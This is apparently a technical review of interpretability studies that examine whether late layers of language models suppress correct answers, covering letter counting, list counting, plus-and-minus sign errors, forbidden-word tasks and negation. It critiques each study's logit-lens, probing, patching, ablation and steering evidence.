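Evidence is mixed on whether later layers generally erase what is in the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compares each layer's output with the residual stream and counts a negative similarity as erasure. After a sharp change around the middle of the network, layers mostly strengthen what is already in the stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) instead compares the direction each neuron reads with the direction it writes. In the later layers of the models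 it covers, most neurons have a negative similarity, which looks more like erasure. Both findings can be true, because the second comparison uses only weights. It counts every neuron equally, however strongly it fires, and leaves out the state of the gate, which can reverse the sign of what a neuron writes.

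## Letter counting in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Datta and colleagues make the most direct claim that late layers suppress correct answers. The effect they report is in the last two layers and concerns the tokens competing to be the answer, unlike the opposition between adjacent layers.

Datta and colleagues tested twelve open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: two sizes each of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, in base and instruction-tuned versions. The base models had to complete sentences such as "The number of p's in apple is". The researchers took the most probable next token as the answer, so the models couldn't reason in writing first. The 10,000 test prompts had true counts of 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, so random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

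The base models were right about 33 per cent of the time. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts, whatever the word. Either pattern gives about that accuracy on a balanced set. The models tended to do worse on vowels, on letters at the start or end of a word, and on words that the tokenizer splits into more pieces.

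### Where the count is readable

For each letter, Datta and colleagues trained linear probes on 1,000 words per count, plus 1,000 words without the letter. At the last token of the word, the probes recovered the count more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers of every model. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for the count within a single token were over 90 per cent accurate in the early layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, accuracy stayed below 80 per cent in every layer.

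Some information about the count therefore seems to be lost before it reaches the position where it is needed. The loss looks too small to explain an accuracy near 33 per cent, and Datta and colleagues conclude that the models have the information but fail to use it. They also say that the count stays readable when the answer is wrong, though they give no separate accuracy for those prompts.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, do give such figures for a related task. They asked seven instruction-tuned models with 14 to 72 billion parameters how many words a list contained. When a model answered wrongly, a probe at the answer position still recovered the true count 85 to 96 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe with shuffled labels did so about 7 per cent of the time.

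### The late-layer figures

Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the models go wrong. They tracked the probability gap between the printed answer and the correct count across the layers, averaged over about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly. The table gives the increase in this gap at each late component, in percentage points.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
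|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last layer, MLP | about 4 | negligible |
| Last layer, attention heads | about 9 | about 0.2 |
| Last layer, MLP | about 8 | about 7.5 |

The increases varied a lot between prompts, but the range within one standard deviation of the average was mostly above zero.

In activation patching, no single attention head stood out as carrying letter information to the end of the prompt, and most heads that helped at all restored less than 5 per cent of the clean result. One head in Qwen2.5-3B, labelled L32 H4, consistently scored between −10 and −15 per cent.

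Datta and colleagues call the late components that widen the gap a negative circuit, which systematically reduces the weight of correct signals in favour of wrong but more probable answers. They describe the forward pass of language models in general as "competitive decoding", in which right and wrong answers exist side by side inside the network, later layers reweight them, and the output depends on "suppression as much as" amplification. If they are right, these models miscount letters because late layers override a correct answer, and adding information or parameters would not fix that.

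For the last layers to suppress the correct count, it has to be a serious candidate for the output before those layers, and they have to lower its logit. The paper reports no logits for individual tokens and no ablations. Its ten appendices cover the probes, the error patterns, the prompts and further patching results.

However, the lens readings before and after the last MLP amount to an ablation of it. Removing the MLP would narrow the gap on these prompts by about 8 points in Qwen and 7.5 in Llama. So the last MLP really does hurt the correct count's standing against the printed answer, and the open question is which of the two tokens it moves. (The lens figure for the last layer's heads doesn't amount to an ablation in this way.)

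### What a wider gap can mean

The probability gap can't distinguish suppression from amplification. Datta and colleagues themselves write that the last MLP amplifies the model's default strategy, which for Qwen is to answer 1. The objections below are this report's own, except where another source is named.

One of the paper's figures may be evidence against suppression. The paper states that the last layer raises the probability of the default answer by about 30 per cent in Qwen and 7 per cent in Llama. Its table shows the last layer widening the gap by about 17 points in Qwen. If both figures are in percentage points and cover the same prompts, the probability of the correct count must have risen by about 13 points in Qwen and fallen by less than 1 in Llama. But the statement may loosely describe the gap itself, particularly as Llama has no single default answer. In that case the paper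 gives no figure for either token.

The correct answer could easily gain probability while the gap widens, because the last layers also have to make a digit the likely next token. Suppose that before the last layer, the wrong answer 1 has a probability of 10 per cent, the correct answer 2 has 5 per cent, and words and punctuation share the rest. If the layer adds 3.9 to the logits of both digits, their probabilities rise to about 60 and 30 per cent. The gap grows from 5 points to about 30, although 1 is still twice as probable as 2, and 2 is about six times as probable as before.

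Using only wrongly answered prompts can make a harmless layer look like a suppressor. For example, the correct count and a rival might be equally probable before the last layer, which then puts one of them 20 points ahead, each equally often. When the correct count ends up ahead, the model answers correctly and the prompt is excluded from the sample. In all the remaining prompts, the layer has put the rival 20 points ahead. This could explain much of the result for Llama, whose answers are close to random.

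This bias matters less for Qwen, which gets nearly all prompts with a count of 2 or 3 wrong anyway. The problem for Qwen is that the sample contains no prompts on which 1 is correct. If the last layer raises 1 just as much on those prompts, it does so regardless of the correct answer.

### Is a readable count a candidate answer?

The probes can't show that the correct count was competing for the output. Datta and colleagues trained a separate set of probes for each letter, so the pattern for two p's may be quite different from the pattern for two a's. To print "2", the model needs a signal that raises that token whichever letter the question is about. The model could represent the spelling of "apple" well enough for a probe to find two p's without having computed the answer. Training a probe on some letters and testing it on others would show whether a common signal exists at the answer position.

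The average over letters also mixes tasks of different difficulty. Datta and colleagues included a count for a letter only if they could find 1,000 words containing the letter that many times. For a letter such as q, the probe may only have had to distinguish words with no q from words with one, which guessing gets right half the time.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) presents evidence that a probe can read a count that has little effect on the model's output. In Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-410M, Garcia compared the directions probes use to read a count with the unembedding vectors of the number tokens. The cosine similarity was at most 0.032 in absolute value, and a statistical test found the alignment no better than for random directions. The similarity was higher, at 0.115, for the token the model was about to predict.

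He also tested letter counting in Qwen3-8B. When he allowed only the digits 1 to 9 as answers, the model was right 49.3 per cent of the time. Retraining only the unembedding vectors of those nine digits raised this to 98.0 per cent. This left every attention head and MLP unchanged, so the count evidently survived all the late layers in readable form, although late components could still lower the logit of the correct digit under the original unembedding.

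Garcia's study is a single-author preprint on different models from Datta and colleagues'. A similarity near zero doesn't prove that the count has no effect on the digit logits, because a probe's direction depends partly on what it has to ignore. The result also may not extend to every kind of counting. Ait Hou and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-32B on lists of 11 words, and describe the correct digit gaining probability in the middle of the network and losing it late. After they forced a first digit of 1, the model gave the second digit 2 a probability of 0.885, and the correct 1 only 0.111. Here the correct digit appears to be a real candidate that ends up less probable than a wrong one, though the evidence covers only one model and one list length.

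### The negative head in Qwen

Datta and colleagues place the head L32 H4 in the final layer and link it to the 9 points they attribute to that layer's heads. But Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and the software they used numbers layers from zero, so the last is layer 35. Unless the label is a mistake, the head is in the fourth layer from the end, so it contributes nothing directly to those 9 points, and three later layers can change its effect.

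The patching experiment also uses different prompts from the logit lens. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model scored the correct count above the average of its two rivals on the clean prompt. For a model that nearly always answers 1, this favours clean prompts whose correct answer is 1, and all three of the paper's example pairs have such a prompt. A negative score on one of these pairs means that the head supports 1 less when 1 is correct than when it is wrong. The logit lens figures come from prompts on which the model wrongly answered 1. The head may well work against a correct answer in the patching experiment, but this doesn't explain why the model answers 1 when 1 is wrong.

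The way they averaged the scores could also inflate a few strong effects. They weighted each score s by its own size:

aggregate = Σ |s| · s / Σ |s|

Suppose a head scores +0.04 in nine cases and −0.30 in the tenth. The ordinary average is +0.006, so the head helps very slightly on average. The weighted average is −0.11, within the range reported for L32 H4. The paper calls L32 H4's effect consistent, and ordinary averages would show whether it is.

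### Larger and newer models

Datta and colleagues found the same patterns, "if not stronger", in the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in the instruction-tuned ones. Most instruction-tuned models alternated between 1 and 2 and were right about 40 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept answering 1 and did slightly better than the others. They attribute this to low counts being more common in natural words, but that can't raise accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each count.

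The paper concludes that late suppression is a structural property that neither scale nor further training removes. However, its lens figures cover only the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. For the other ten models, it shows accuracy, probe and patching results, and states without showing figures that the lens results were very similar.

More recent models do better on at least one related task, counting all the characters in a string. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on this. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters were right 69.8, 88.0 and 95.8 per cent of the time. Scale clearly helps here, though counting every character is a different task from counting how often one letter occurs. Splitting words into tokens still caused errors. Without examples or written reasoning, accuracy across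 the models tested fell from 97.7 per cent for English words of one token to 46.2 per cent for words of six or more.

The evidence on letter counting in commercial chatbots is mostly anecdotal. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading models could count the r's in "strawberry" when asked directly, but slight variations on the question still caused errors. It also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the "strawberry" question. In April 2026 the official ChatGPT account announced that the chatbot could now count the r's correctly, and TechRadar (2026) reported that users soon made it fail on "cranberry".

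Written reasoning doesn't always prevent these errors. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) notes that models often count the letters correctly one by one in their reasoning and then give a wrong total.

### Ablations in other counting tasks

Two studies of list counting ran the kind of intervention that the letter-counting study lacks. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small instruction-tuned models to count the copies of a word in a list containing only that word. Given ten copies of "apple" separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The logit lens showed 10 as the top number before the layer 26 MLP and 14 after it. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists 28 layers for this model, so the MLP is close to the end but not in the last layer.

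Venkatesh replaced this MLP's output with its average on lists of distinct words. This moved the logit difference towards the correct count by 1.9 to 5.9 at all six list lengths he tested, which ranged from 8 to 15 words. The answer became correct for 11 words but was one too high for 10 and 12. The MLP therefore contributes to the errors. But the lens reading before the MLP was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, so for 11 and 12 words the MLP replaced one wrong answer with another.

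In Llama-3.2-1B, a late MLP pushes the output towards 8 for every tested list of 8 to 15 words. Setting the MLP to zero never corrected a wrong answer, and on a list of 8 words it changed the correct 8 to a 7. To suppress the correct answer, the MLP would have to change its target with the length of the list. It instead pushes towards 8 each time, which helps when 8 is correct.

Whether the larger model's MLP looks like a negative component or a helpful one depends on how the prompt separates the words. With spaces, it increased the wrong answer's lead over the correct one by 1.75. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars, it reduced that lead by 2.1 to 4.1. Venkatesh tested only one prompt per condition, so these figures may not hold more generally.

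Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B both tend to answer with a nearby even number when a list has an odd length. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of a late MLP by −0.5, which reverses and halves it. This corrected about 20 per cent of these errors in Qwen but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma, so the same error may have different causes in different models. Across all of Qwen's answers, it corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. The MLP therefore helps more often than it hurts on this task, even though it contributes to some of the errors.

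### The measurement that would decide

Datta and colleagues already have the lens readings needed to separate suppression from the alternatives. They would only need to report the centred logits of 1, 2 and 3 before and after the last MLP, and include the prompts the model answers correctly. The table shows the change each explanation predicts, in made-up units. The last row assumes the three centred logits start at 6, 5 and 4.

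| What the last MLP does | Change in 1, 2 and 3 when the true count is 1 | Change in 1, 2 and 3 when the true count is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the correct count | −1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Raises 1 by default | +1, 0, 0 | +1, 0, 0 |
| Raises every digit | +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1 |
| Stretches all logits by 20 per cent | +1.2, +1, +0.8 | +1.2, +1, +0.8 |

If 1 already leads and the true count is 2, any of these explanations can account for a wider probability gap between the two digits. Prompts with a true count of 1 best separate suppression from a default preference for 1, since a suppressor would lower the probability of 1 and a default preference would raise it. Larger digits and some common words should serve as bystanders, as in the general test. Swapping the MLP's output between "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of p's in apple is" would be a useful further check.

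The published evidence on Qwen best fits a default preference for the answer 1. The model gives that answer almost regardless of the word, and the paper describes the last MLP as amplifying it. Llama is harder to judge, because the selection of wrong answers could produce much of its 7.5 points.

Gemma 2 needs an extra step. As *Gemma 2* (2024) specifies, the model replaces each raw logit o with

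30 · tanh(o / 30)

which keeps it between −30 and 30. The components' contributions add up to the raw logit and not to the capped one, so the formula for a token's logit in Datta and colleagues' paper, which has no cap, doesn't describe Gemma's actual output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared Gemma 2 with and without the cap. The cap accounted for most of the difference between Gemma 2 and other models in how well a linear approximation describes the output.

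Because of the cap, adding the same amount to every raw logit changes the probabilities. Raw logits of 14 and 10 become 13.07 and 9.65, a lead of 3.42. If a component adds 10 to both raw logits, the lead after capping shrinks to 2.44. A Gemma component can therefore weaken the leading answer without favouring any other token. Distinguishing this from suppression would require comparing the raw logits, which reflect what the MLP wrote, with the capped ones, which determine the probabilities.

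## Wrong signs in written mathematics

Unlike the lens figures for letter counting, a study of wrong plus and minus signs includes correct answers. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) collected solutions in which a model writes one wrong sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They measured how far each late layer pushed towards the written sign, separately for solutions with a plus and solutions with a minus.

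One example is the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, a single number calculated from a grid of 16. The usual method multiplies each number in the top row by a smaller determinant, then combines the four products with the signs plus, minus, plus, minus. Qwen2.5-72B calculated every product correctly but wrote a minus before the third one. This turned −120 into +120, so the model answered 323 instead of 83.

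The other task is integration by parts, which uses the rule

∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du

Harder integrals need the rule more than once. Each use puts a new minus sign inside the previous step, where a model can easily mishandle it.

The determinant task comes from *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq, 2026), an earlier benchmark by the same researchers. It tested ten models on 660 linear algebra problems, and 270 of the 1,156 failures were sign errors. The four models weakest at determinants made 221 of these errors, and Gemini 3.0 Pro made none. Two of those four, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, are also in the study of internal layers.

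### Design

The other three models in the study are Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B and Phi-4 (14B). Together, the five models supplied 3,253 cases, of which 1,528 were sign errors and 1,725 were correct solutions. Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases (the discovery batch) to choose which layers to study and tested on the other 2,253 (the held-out batch). Before testing each model on the held-out batch, they recorded six predictions for it, nearly all with a threshold. Of the 29 predictions with a threshold, 23 passed. Four of the six failures were near misses on Gemma, whose recorded layers turned out not to be the strongest ones.

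For these tests, the researchers fed each finished solution back into the model up to the token before the sign and took all measurements there, without having the model write a new solution. Their main measure is the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the opposite sign's logit.

The replay did not always reproduce the original choice. The models wrote their solutions at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token, so the written sign should lead in every replay. In Gemma, the wrong sign it had written led in only 66 of the 126 held-out determinant errors.

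When the written sign ends up clearly ahead, its lead usually peaks late. Among errors with a final lead of at least 2, the share that peaked in the last quarter of the network ranged across models from 72 to 97 per cent on determinants and from 70 to 100 per cent on integration. A late peak does not indicate an error, since correct signs mostly peaked just as late. The correct signs in simple subtractions such as 476 − 675 also mostly peaked late in four of the five models.

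An early lead on a logit-lens plot can come from the preceding token and have nothing to do with the problem. In Qwen, the token before the sign is usually "})", which closes a LaTeX expression. This token's embedding alone puts minus ahead of plus by 4.87, before any layer has run. The lead disappears in the middle layers, and minus leads again only near the end. The plot could therefore be misread as showing that the model computed the answer early, suppressed it and then recovered it.

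### Stamps and amplifiers

Let a be how much more a layer directly adds to the logit of minus than to the logit of plus. The layer then added a to the written sign's lead over the other sign if the model wrote minus, and −a if it wrote plus.

Agarwal and colleagues call a layer an amplifier if it supports whichever sign the model wrote, and a stamp if it pushes towards the same sign regardless of what the model wrote. Every stamp they found among the chosen layers pushes towards minus. Amplifiers and minus stamps both support minus when the model writes minus, so they can be distinguished only in solutions where it writes plus.

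On determinant errors, Llama's layer 79 (L79), the last of its 80 layers, adds 2.99 to the written sign's lead when the model writes plus and 1.13 when it writes minus. L79 is therefore an amplifier, since it strengthens whichever sign the model writes. Qwen's L75 adds 1.74 to the written sign's lead when the model wrongly writes minus, but reduces it by 0.72 when the model wrongly writes plus and by 1.02 when it correctly writes plus. L75 is therefore a stamp, since it pushes towards minus whichever sign the model writes.

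The table shows the average push towards minus, a, for one MLP in each model on determinants. The fixed part is the mean of the two groups. The adaptive part is half the difference between them, which measures how much the push follows the written sign.

| Layer and cases | Model wrote plus | Model wrote minus | Fixed part | Adaptive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama L79, errors | −2.99 | +1.13 | −0.93 | 2.06 |
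| Llama L79, correct | −3.38 | +2.76 | −0.31 | 3.07 |
| Qwen L75, errors | +0.72 | +1.74 | +1.23 | 0.51 |
| Qwen L75, correct | +1.02 | +1.72 | +1.37 | 0.35 |
| Gemma L58, errors | +0.98 | +2.18 | +1.58 | 0.60 |
| Gemma L58, correct | −2.30 | +4.56 | +1.13 | 3.43 |
| Phi L39, errors | −1.56 | +0.97 | −0.30 | 1.27 |
| Mistral L39, errors | +0.14 | +0.18 | +0.16 | 0.02 |

Most layers act partly as stamps and partly as amplifiers. Qwen's stamp pushes harder towards minus when the model writes minus, and Llama's amplifier leans towards plus on errors. Gemma's L58 acts as a stamp on errors and as an amplifier on correct answers, so its label depends on the cases examined.

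Patching gives further evidence that Qwen's stamps are fixed, meaning that their output is much the same whether or not the model is making a mistake. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the output of L75 in correct solutions with its average output in wrong ones, the written sign's lead fell by only 0.29. The same replacement at L78, the other stamp, changed the lead by 0.04. Neither replacement made any of the 141 answers wrong.

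The stamp at L78 also predates Qwen's instruction tuning. In short arithmetic completions, the base model's L78 pushed towards minus by 3.44 when the written sign was minus and by 1.23 when it was plus. In the instruction-tuned version, the pushes on the same texts were 4.82 and 1.99, respectively. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this push comes from written mathematics, which marks negative results with a minus but usually leaves out the plus on positive ones. They haven't counted signs in any training data to check this.

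The amplifier label is harder to establish because it means that the layer strengthens a choice the model has already made. The cases are grouped by the sign the model wrote, which depends on the sum of all the layers' contributions. A layer whose push varies enough to decide some of the cases itself will therefore tend to push towards the written sign and look like an amplifier. In Llama's errors, the written sign's median lead is still about zero halfway through the network, so L79 may be making part of the choice. Comparing L79's push with the lead just before that layer would help to show how much.

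### Lowering one sign or raising the other

The test separates fixed pushes from adaptive ones, but it can't distinguish suppressing one sign from amplifying the other because it measures only the difference between their logits. L75's push of 1.02 against a correct plus could come from lowering the logit for plus or raising the one for minus. Likewise, an adaptive layer labeled an "amplifier" could support the written sign entirely by lowering the other sign's logit.

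Agarwal and colleagues build the comparison into their sign direction:

d = W_U[minus] − W_U[plus]

They then multiply each entry by the gain of the final normalisation and scale the result to length 1. They say that moving the residual stream along this direction raises minus by exactly as much as it lowers plus. That is true only if the two unembedding vectors are equally long after the gain is applied. If minus were (2, 0) and plus (0, 1), with a gain of 1, then d would be (2, −1). A step of d would raise minus by 4 and lower plus by 1.

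Even with vectors of equal length, this describes only the layer's effect along d. The layer's output also has components at right angles to d, which can raise or lower both signs' logits together without changing the lead. Comparing each sign's centred logit with those of an equals sign, a bracket and a few digits would show which sign the layer moves. This comparison would need no data beyond the replayed solutions.

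Whether a stamp helps or hurts the correct answer therefore depends on the problem. L75 favours minus over plus, so it helps when minus is correct and hurts when plus is correct. This resembles the default preference for 1 that best explains Qwen's letter counts, and here the correct answers confirm that the push is present whichever sign is right.

### The rescue layer

Qwen writes some correct pluses despite its stamps. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to L77, which lies between the two stamps and pushes hardest for plus in the solutions where the model writes plus. They call it a rescue layer and conclude that Qwen makes mistakes when nothing opposes its default minus.

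But L77 also supports wrong answers. On the determinant errors in the discovery batch, it contributed more to the wrong sign's lead than any other MLP, by 1.12 on average. In 30 of those 59 errors the wrong sign was a plus, so pushing for plus favored the wrong answer. On the held-out integration errors, where the wrong sign was always a minus, ablating L77 reduced that sign's lead by 0.46. L77 therefore supports minus in some cases, so it looks more like an amplifier than a layer that specifically suppresses minus.

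The single-layer ablations used only errors. Removing L77 when the model processes solutions with a correct plus, and checking whether the plus changes to a minus, would test the rescue claim directly.

### Ablating five layers at once

Removing one layer usually made little difference. Outside Llama, removing a single MLP reduced the wrong sign's lead by at most 0.63 on the held-out errors, and removing a single attention head reduced it by at most 0.46 in any model tested. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ablated five late MLPs together in each model and compared the effect with that of 40 random sets of five layers.

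| Model | Change in the wrong sign's lead, determinants | Change, integration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.25 | −7.09 |
| Qwen | −2.52 | −0.98 |
| Gemma | −1.24 | −0.91 |
| Mistral | −0.32 | −0.34 |
| Phi | −0.19 | −0.04 |

Both of Llama's results, and Qwen's result on determinants, exceeded those of every random set. The layers contribute to the wrong signs in these models, though most of the errors remained. On integration, Llama's average lead fell from 14.61 to 7.52, and only one of the 21 errors changed sign.

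The ablation's average effect in Mistral was small, but it reduced the wrong sign's lead by 2.73 in the 66 determinant errors where that lead was at least 2. In Phi, the random sets reduced the lead by 2.70 on average, far more than the chosen layers did. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that about 15 MLPs in Phi write the sign redundantly. Ablating all 15 on the discovery errors lowered the lead by only 1.34, when the median lead was 17.8.

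Part of this apparent redundancy may come from the method. L39 is Phi's last layer, so no later layer can compensate for ablating it. The layer contributes 1.16 to the wrong sign's lead on the held-out determinant errors, yet ablating it reduces the lead by only about 0.17. The paper describes the ablation in one place as replacing a layer's output with its average, and in another as removing only the part along the sign direction. Removing that part from L39 should have lowered the lead by about 1.16.

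Replacement with an average would explain the smaller figure. About 86 per cent of Phi's determinant errors have a minus, so an average over such cases would also push towards minus and leave most of the effect in place. The same problem would affect any stamp. A change in the normalisation scale could also hide some of the effect.

### Steering the sign

For the steering experiments, Agarwal and colleagues changed the output h of two late MLPs in each model to

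h − α (h · d̂) d̂

where d̂ is the sign direction at length 1 and α is the dose. If the layer originally pushed towards minus by a, it now pushes by (1 − α) a. A dose of 1 removes the push. A dose of 3, which the main results use, reverses it and doubles its size. The paper calls this "minus-removal", but the formula treats both signs alike. Where a layer pushes towards plus, the same edit makes it push towards minus.

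The table shows results at a dose of 3, with determinants first and integration second in each cell. A wrong minus counts as flipped if the edit puts the plus sign ahead of it, and a correct sign counts as broken if the edit puts the wrong sign ahead.

| Model | Wrong minus flipped | Correct minus broken | Correct plus broken | Mean change in a wrong minus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 39%, 54% | 59%, 37% | 10%, 0% | −6.2, −6.3 |
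| Qwen | 28%, 37% | 42%, 0% | 0%, no cases | −7.8, −7.4 |
| Llama | 35%, 81% | 95%, 100% | 0%, 0% | −4.5, −17.9 |
| Mistral | 34%, 76% | 63%, 75% | 79%, 93% | −0.7, −6.8 |
| Phi | 3%, 4% | 1%, 0% | 4%, 0% | −8.8, −14.9 |

The effect is specific to the sign direction, since a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minuses. However, the edit also changes correct signs. In Llama, it flipped 42 of 121 wrong minuses on determinants and made 131 of 138 correct ones wrong. In 9 of those 42 flips, the replayed model already favoured the correct plus, and the edit moved it to the wrong minus.

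Qwen's integration results are the main exception, since the edit flipped 13 of 35 wrong minuses and none of 50 correct ones. The correct minuses may have survived because they had larger leads, so this needn't mean that the edit affects errors selectively.

### Why Phi resists

The Phi results are the main evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Nearly all of Phi's wrong signs peak in the last quarter of the network, yet steering the late layers flips almost none of them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) summarises a related 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that locating a fact in a model doesn't predict whether editing it will succeed.

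Liu's own study shows a similar gap between detecting a failure and correcting it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe identified one kind of failure on medical questions with 71.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for always guessing the more common class. None of 29 ways of adding a fixed direction to the residual stream improved the model's answers. The probe's signal was weak, and most of the direction marking this failure overlapped with a more general difference between right and wrong answers.

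In Phi, by contrast, the edit does affect the sign. On determinants, it lowered the wrong minus sign's lead by 8.8 on average, more than in any other model, but the lead was so large to begin with that the sign rarely flipped.

Steering lowered the wrong sign's lead by similar amounts in Phi and Llama, but it flipped far fewer errors in Phi, where the lead was larger to begin with. On the held-out determinant errors, the two steered layers contribute 2.82 to the lead in Phi and 2.78 in Llama. A dose of 3 should lower the lead by about three times that contribution, or 8.4, if nothing else responds. Counting only cases where the wrong sign led before steering, the lead fell by 8.0 in Phi and 7.2 in Llama. Steering flipped 6 of 145 errors in Phi and 71 of 163 in Llama. The average lead before steering was about 19.5 in Phi, while the median in Llama was 7.1, even after excluding leads below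 2.

The size of the lead is the difference between two logits in the unedited replay, so it can be measured without intervening, contrary to what Agarwal and colleagues say. A layer's direct contribution and the existing lead together therefore give a good estimate of whether steering will flip the sign, while the layer's position does not show this. Phi does flip at higher doses. At a dose of 12, steering L39 alone flipped 29 of 40 integration errors in the discovery batch.

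### Do amplifiers resist steering?

The paper also predicts that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Llama fits this prediction poorly. The paper calls it a pure amplifier, yet steering flipped 81 per cent of its wrong minus signs on integration, the highest rate for any model on either task.

That figure doesn't measure the effect of steering L79, because on integration the researchers steered L77 and L78. On determinants they steered L77 and L79 together and flipped 35 per cent of Llama's wrong minuses. The rates for the two models with stamps, Gemma and Qwen, were 39 and 28 per cent. Without the nine harmful flips, Llama's rate is 27 per cent, about the same as Qwen's. Mistral also fits poorly, because its L39 has no clear role on errors, yet steering flipped 76 per cent of its wrong minuses on integration.

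The size of the push relative to the lead better explains Llama's results. On the held-out integration errors, the wrong sign led by 14.6 on average, and steering lowered the lead of a wrong minus by 20.7. Phi's integration errors mostly had leads of 28 to 32, and the edit lowered them by about 15.

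## Suppression that the task calls for

Some tasks require a model to avoid a word it would otherwise produce. They show what suppression looks like when a task calls for it, and also that a model can avoid a word without suppressing it.

### Forbidden facts

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023; not the team that studied the Mary and John sentences) gave the chat version of Llama-2 7B the start of a factual sentence, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The model had to complete it truthfully in one word, without using a forbidden word. In a competing prompt, the forbidden word is the right answer, "California". In the matching non-competing prompt, it is a wrong answer such as "Florida" or an unrelated word such as "floor".

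Telling the model not to give the right answer cut that answer's odds more than a thousandfold on average. This average covers only cases where the instruction worked, because the researchers kept only facts for which the odds fell at least a hundredfold.

They split the final residual vector into 1,057 parts: the embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. In first-order patching, they took the vector from the non-competing prompt, swapped in one component's output from the competing prompt, and recomputed the normalisation and the answer's probability. The other components' outputs stay fixed, so this measures only the swapped component's direct effect, including any change in the normalisation's scale.

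They expressed the effect as a log Bayes factor, which is the change in log odds when the probability goes from p to p′:

log₁₀(p′ / (1 − p′)) − log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

If a head's output lowers the probability of "California" from 90 to 50 per cent, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1. The log Bayes factor is then about −0.95 in base 10, or −2.2 in natural logarithms. Lowering only the logit of "California" by 2.2 would have the same effect. The measure also stays sensitive near 0 and 1. A rise from 99 to 99.9999 per cent is less than one percentage point, but its base-10 log Bayes factor is about 4.

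However, raising a rival token could produce the same log Bayes factor, as with any change in a single token's probability. The answer that replaces the forbidden one is better evidence. If the model's top four tokens are normally "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", forbidding the right answer reliably produces "Tennis". We would expect this if the components lower the right answer and its close variants without changing the rest of the ranking.

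The heads' weights fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues calculated how each head changes the score of a token it attends to, relative to its effect on other tokens. The average was −1.22 for the ten most important heads and +0.12 for the rest.

### How 35 components do it

Swapping in the 35 highest-ranked components (28 heads and 7 MLPs) suppressed the right answer as strongly as swapping in all 1,057. In the 13B and 70B models, this took 36 and 34 components. These components only match the net effect, though. The lowest-ranked components seem to counteract the suppression, so more than 35 are probably involved.

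The 35 heads don't all work the same way. The strongest head, 18.9, is just past the middle of the network and gives the forbidden word 57.1 per cent of its attention. Head 31.27, in the last layer, gives it 0.04 per cent. The top suppressors also attend more to the forbidden word when it is the right answer, much like GPT-2's head 10.7, which attends to words the model is about to repeat.

Some of the heads use faulty heuristics. Head 27.29 tends to attend to "California" even when another word is forbidden. With "floor" forbidden, the model completed the Golden Gate sentence with "California" 96.3 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues then added "from California" to the prompt's phrase "You are an obedient assistant", the probability of "California" fell to 17.7 per cent, and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

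Restoring the top suppressor head's output from the original prompt brought "California" back to 37.3 per cent. Restoring the top three heads gave 59.9 per cent, and adding the top four MLPs gave 94.3 per cent. In this case, middle and late components suppress a correct answer that the task does not rule out. A similar change to the prompt also worked on the 13B model, but the researchers found none that worked on the 70B model, which they studied in less detail.

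### Negation without much suppression

The prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" also rules out certain words. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers two ways a model could handle it. Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the logits of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that raises the logits of suitable answers such as "dog". "Dog" can then score higher than "frog" even if no component lowers the logit of "frog".

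They paired 648 prompts of this kind with versions that replace "not" with "indeed". Six base models of around 7 billion parameters chose correctly between two answers, such as "frog" and "dog", on more than 91 per cent of the "indeed" prompts but only 45 to 58 per cent of the "not" prompts. Yet in at least 95 per cent of pairs, "not" moved the logit difference in the right direction.

Attention in the second half of the network causes many of the errors. Zhou and colleagues restricted the last token's attention, from a chosen layer onward, to itself and the first token of the prompt. With the best layer, accuracy on the "not" prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent in Mistral-7B. They chose the layer using the same prompts they measured accuracy on, which probably exaggerates the gain.

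They conclude that these heads promote "frog" because it often occurs near "amphibian". But accuracy depends only on which of the two answers has the higher logit, so the heads could just as well be lowering the logit of "dog".

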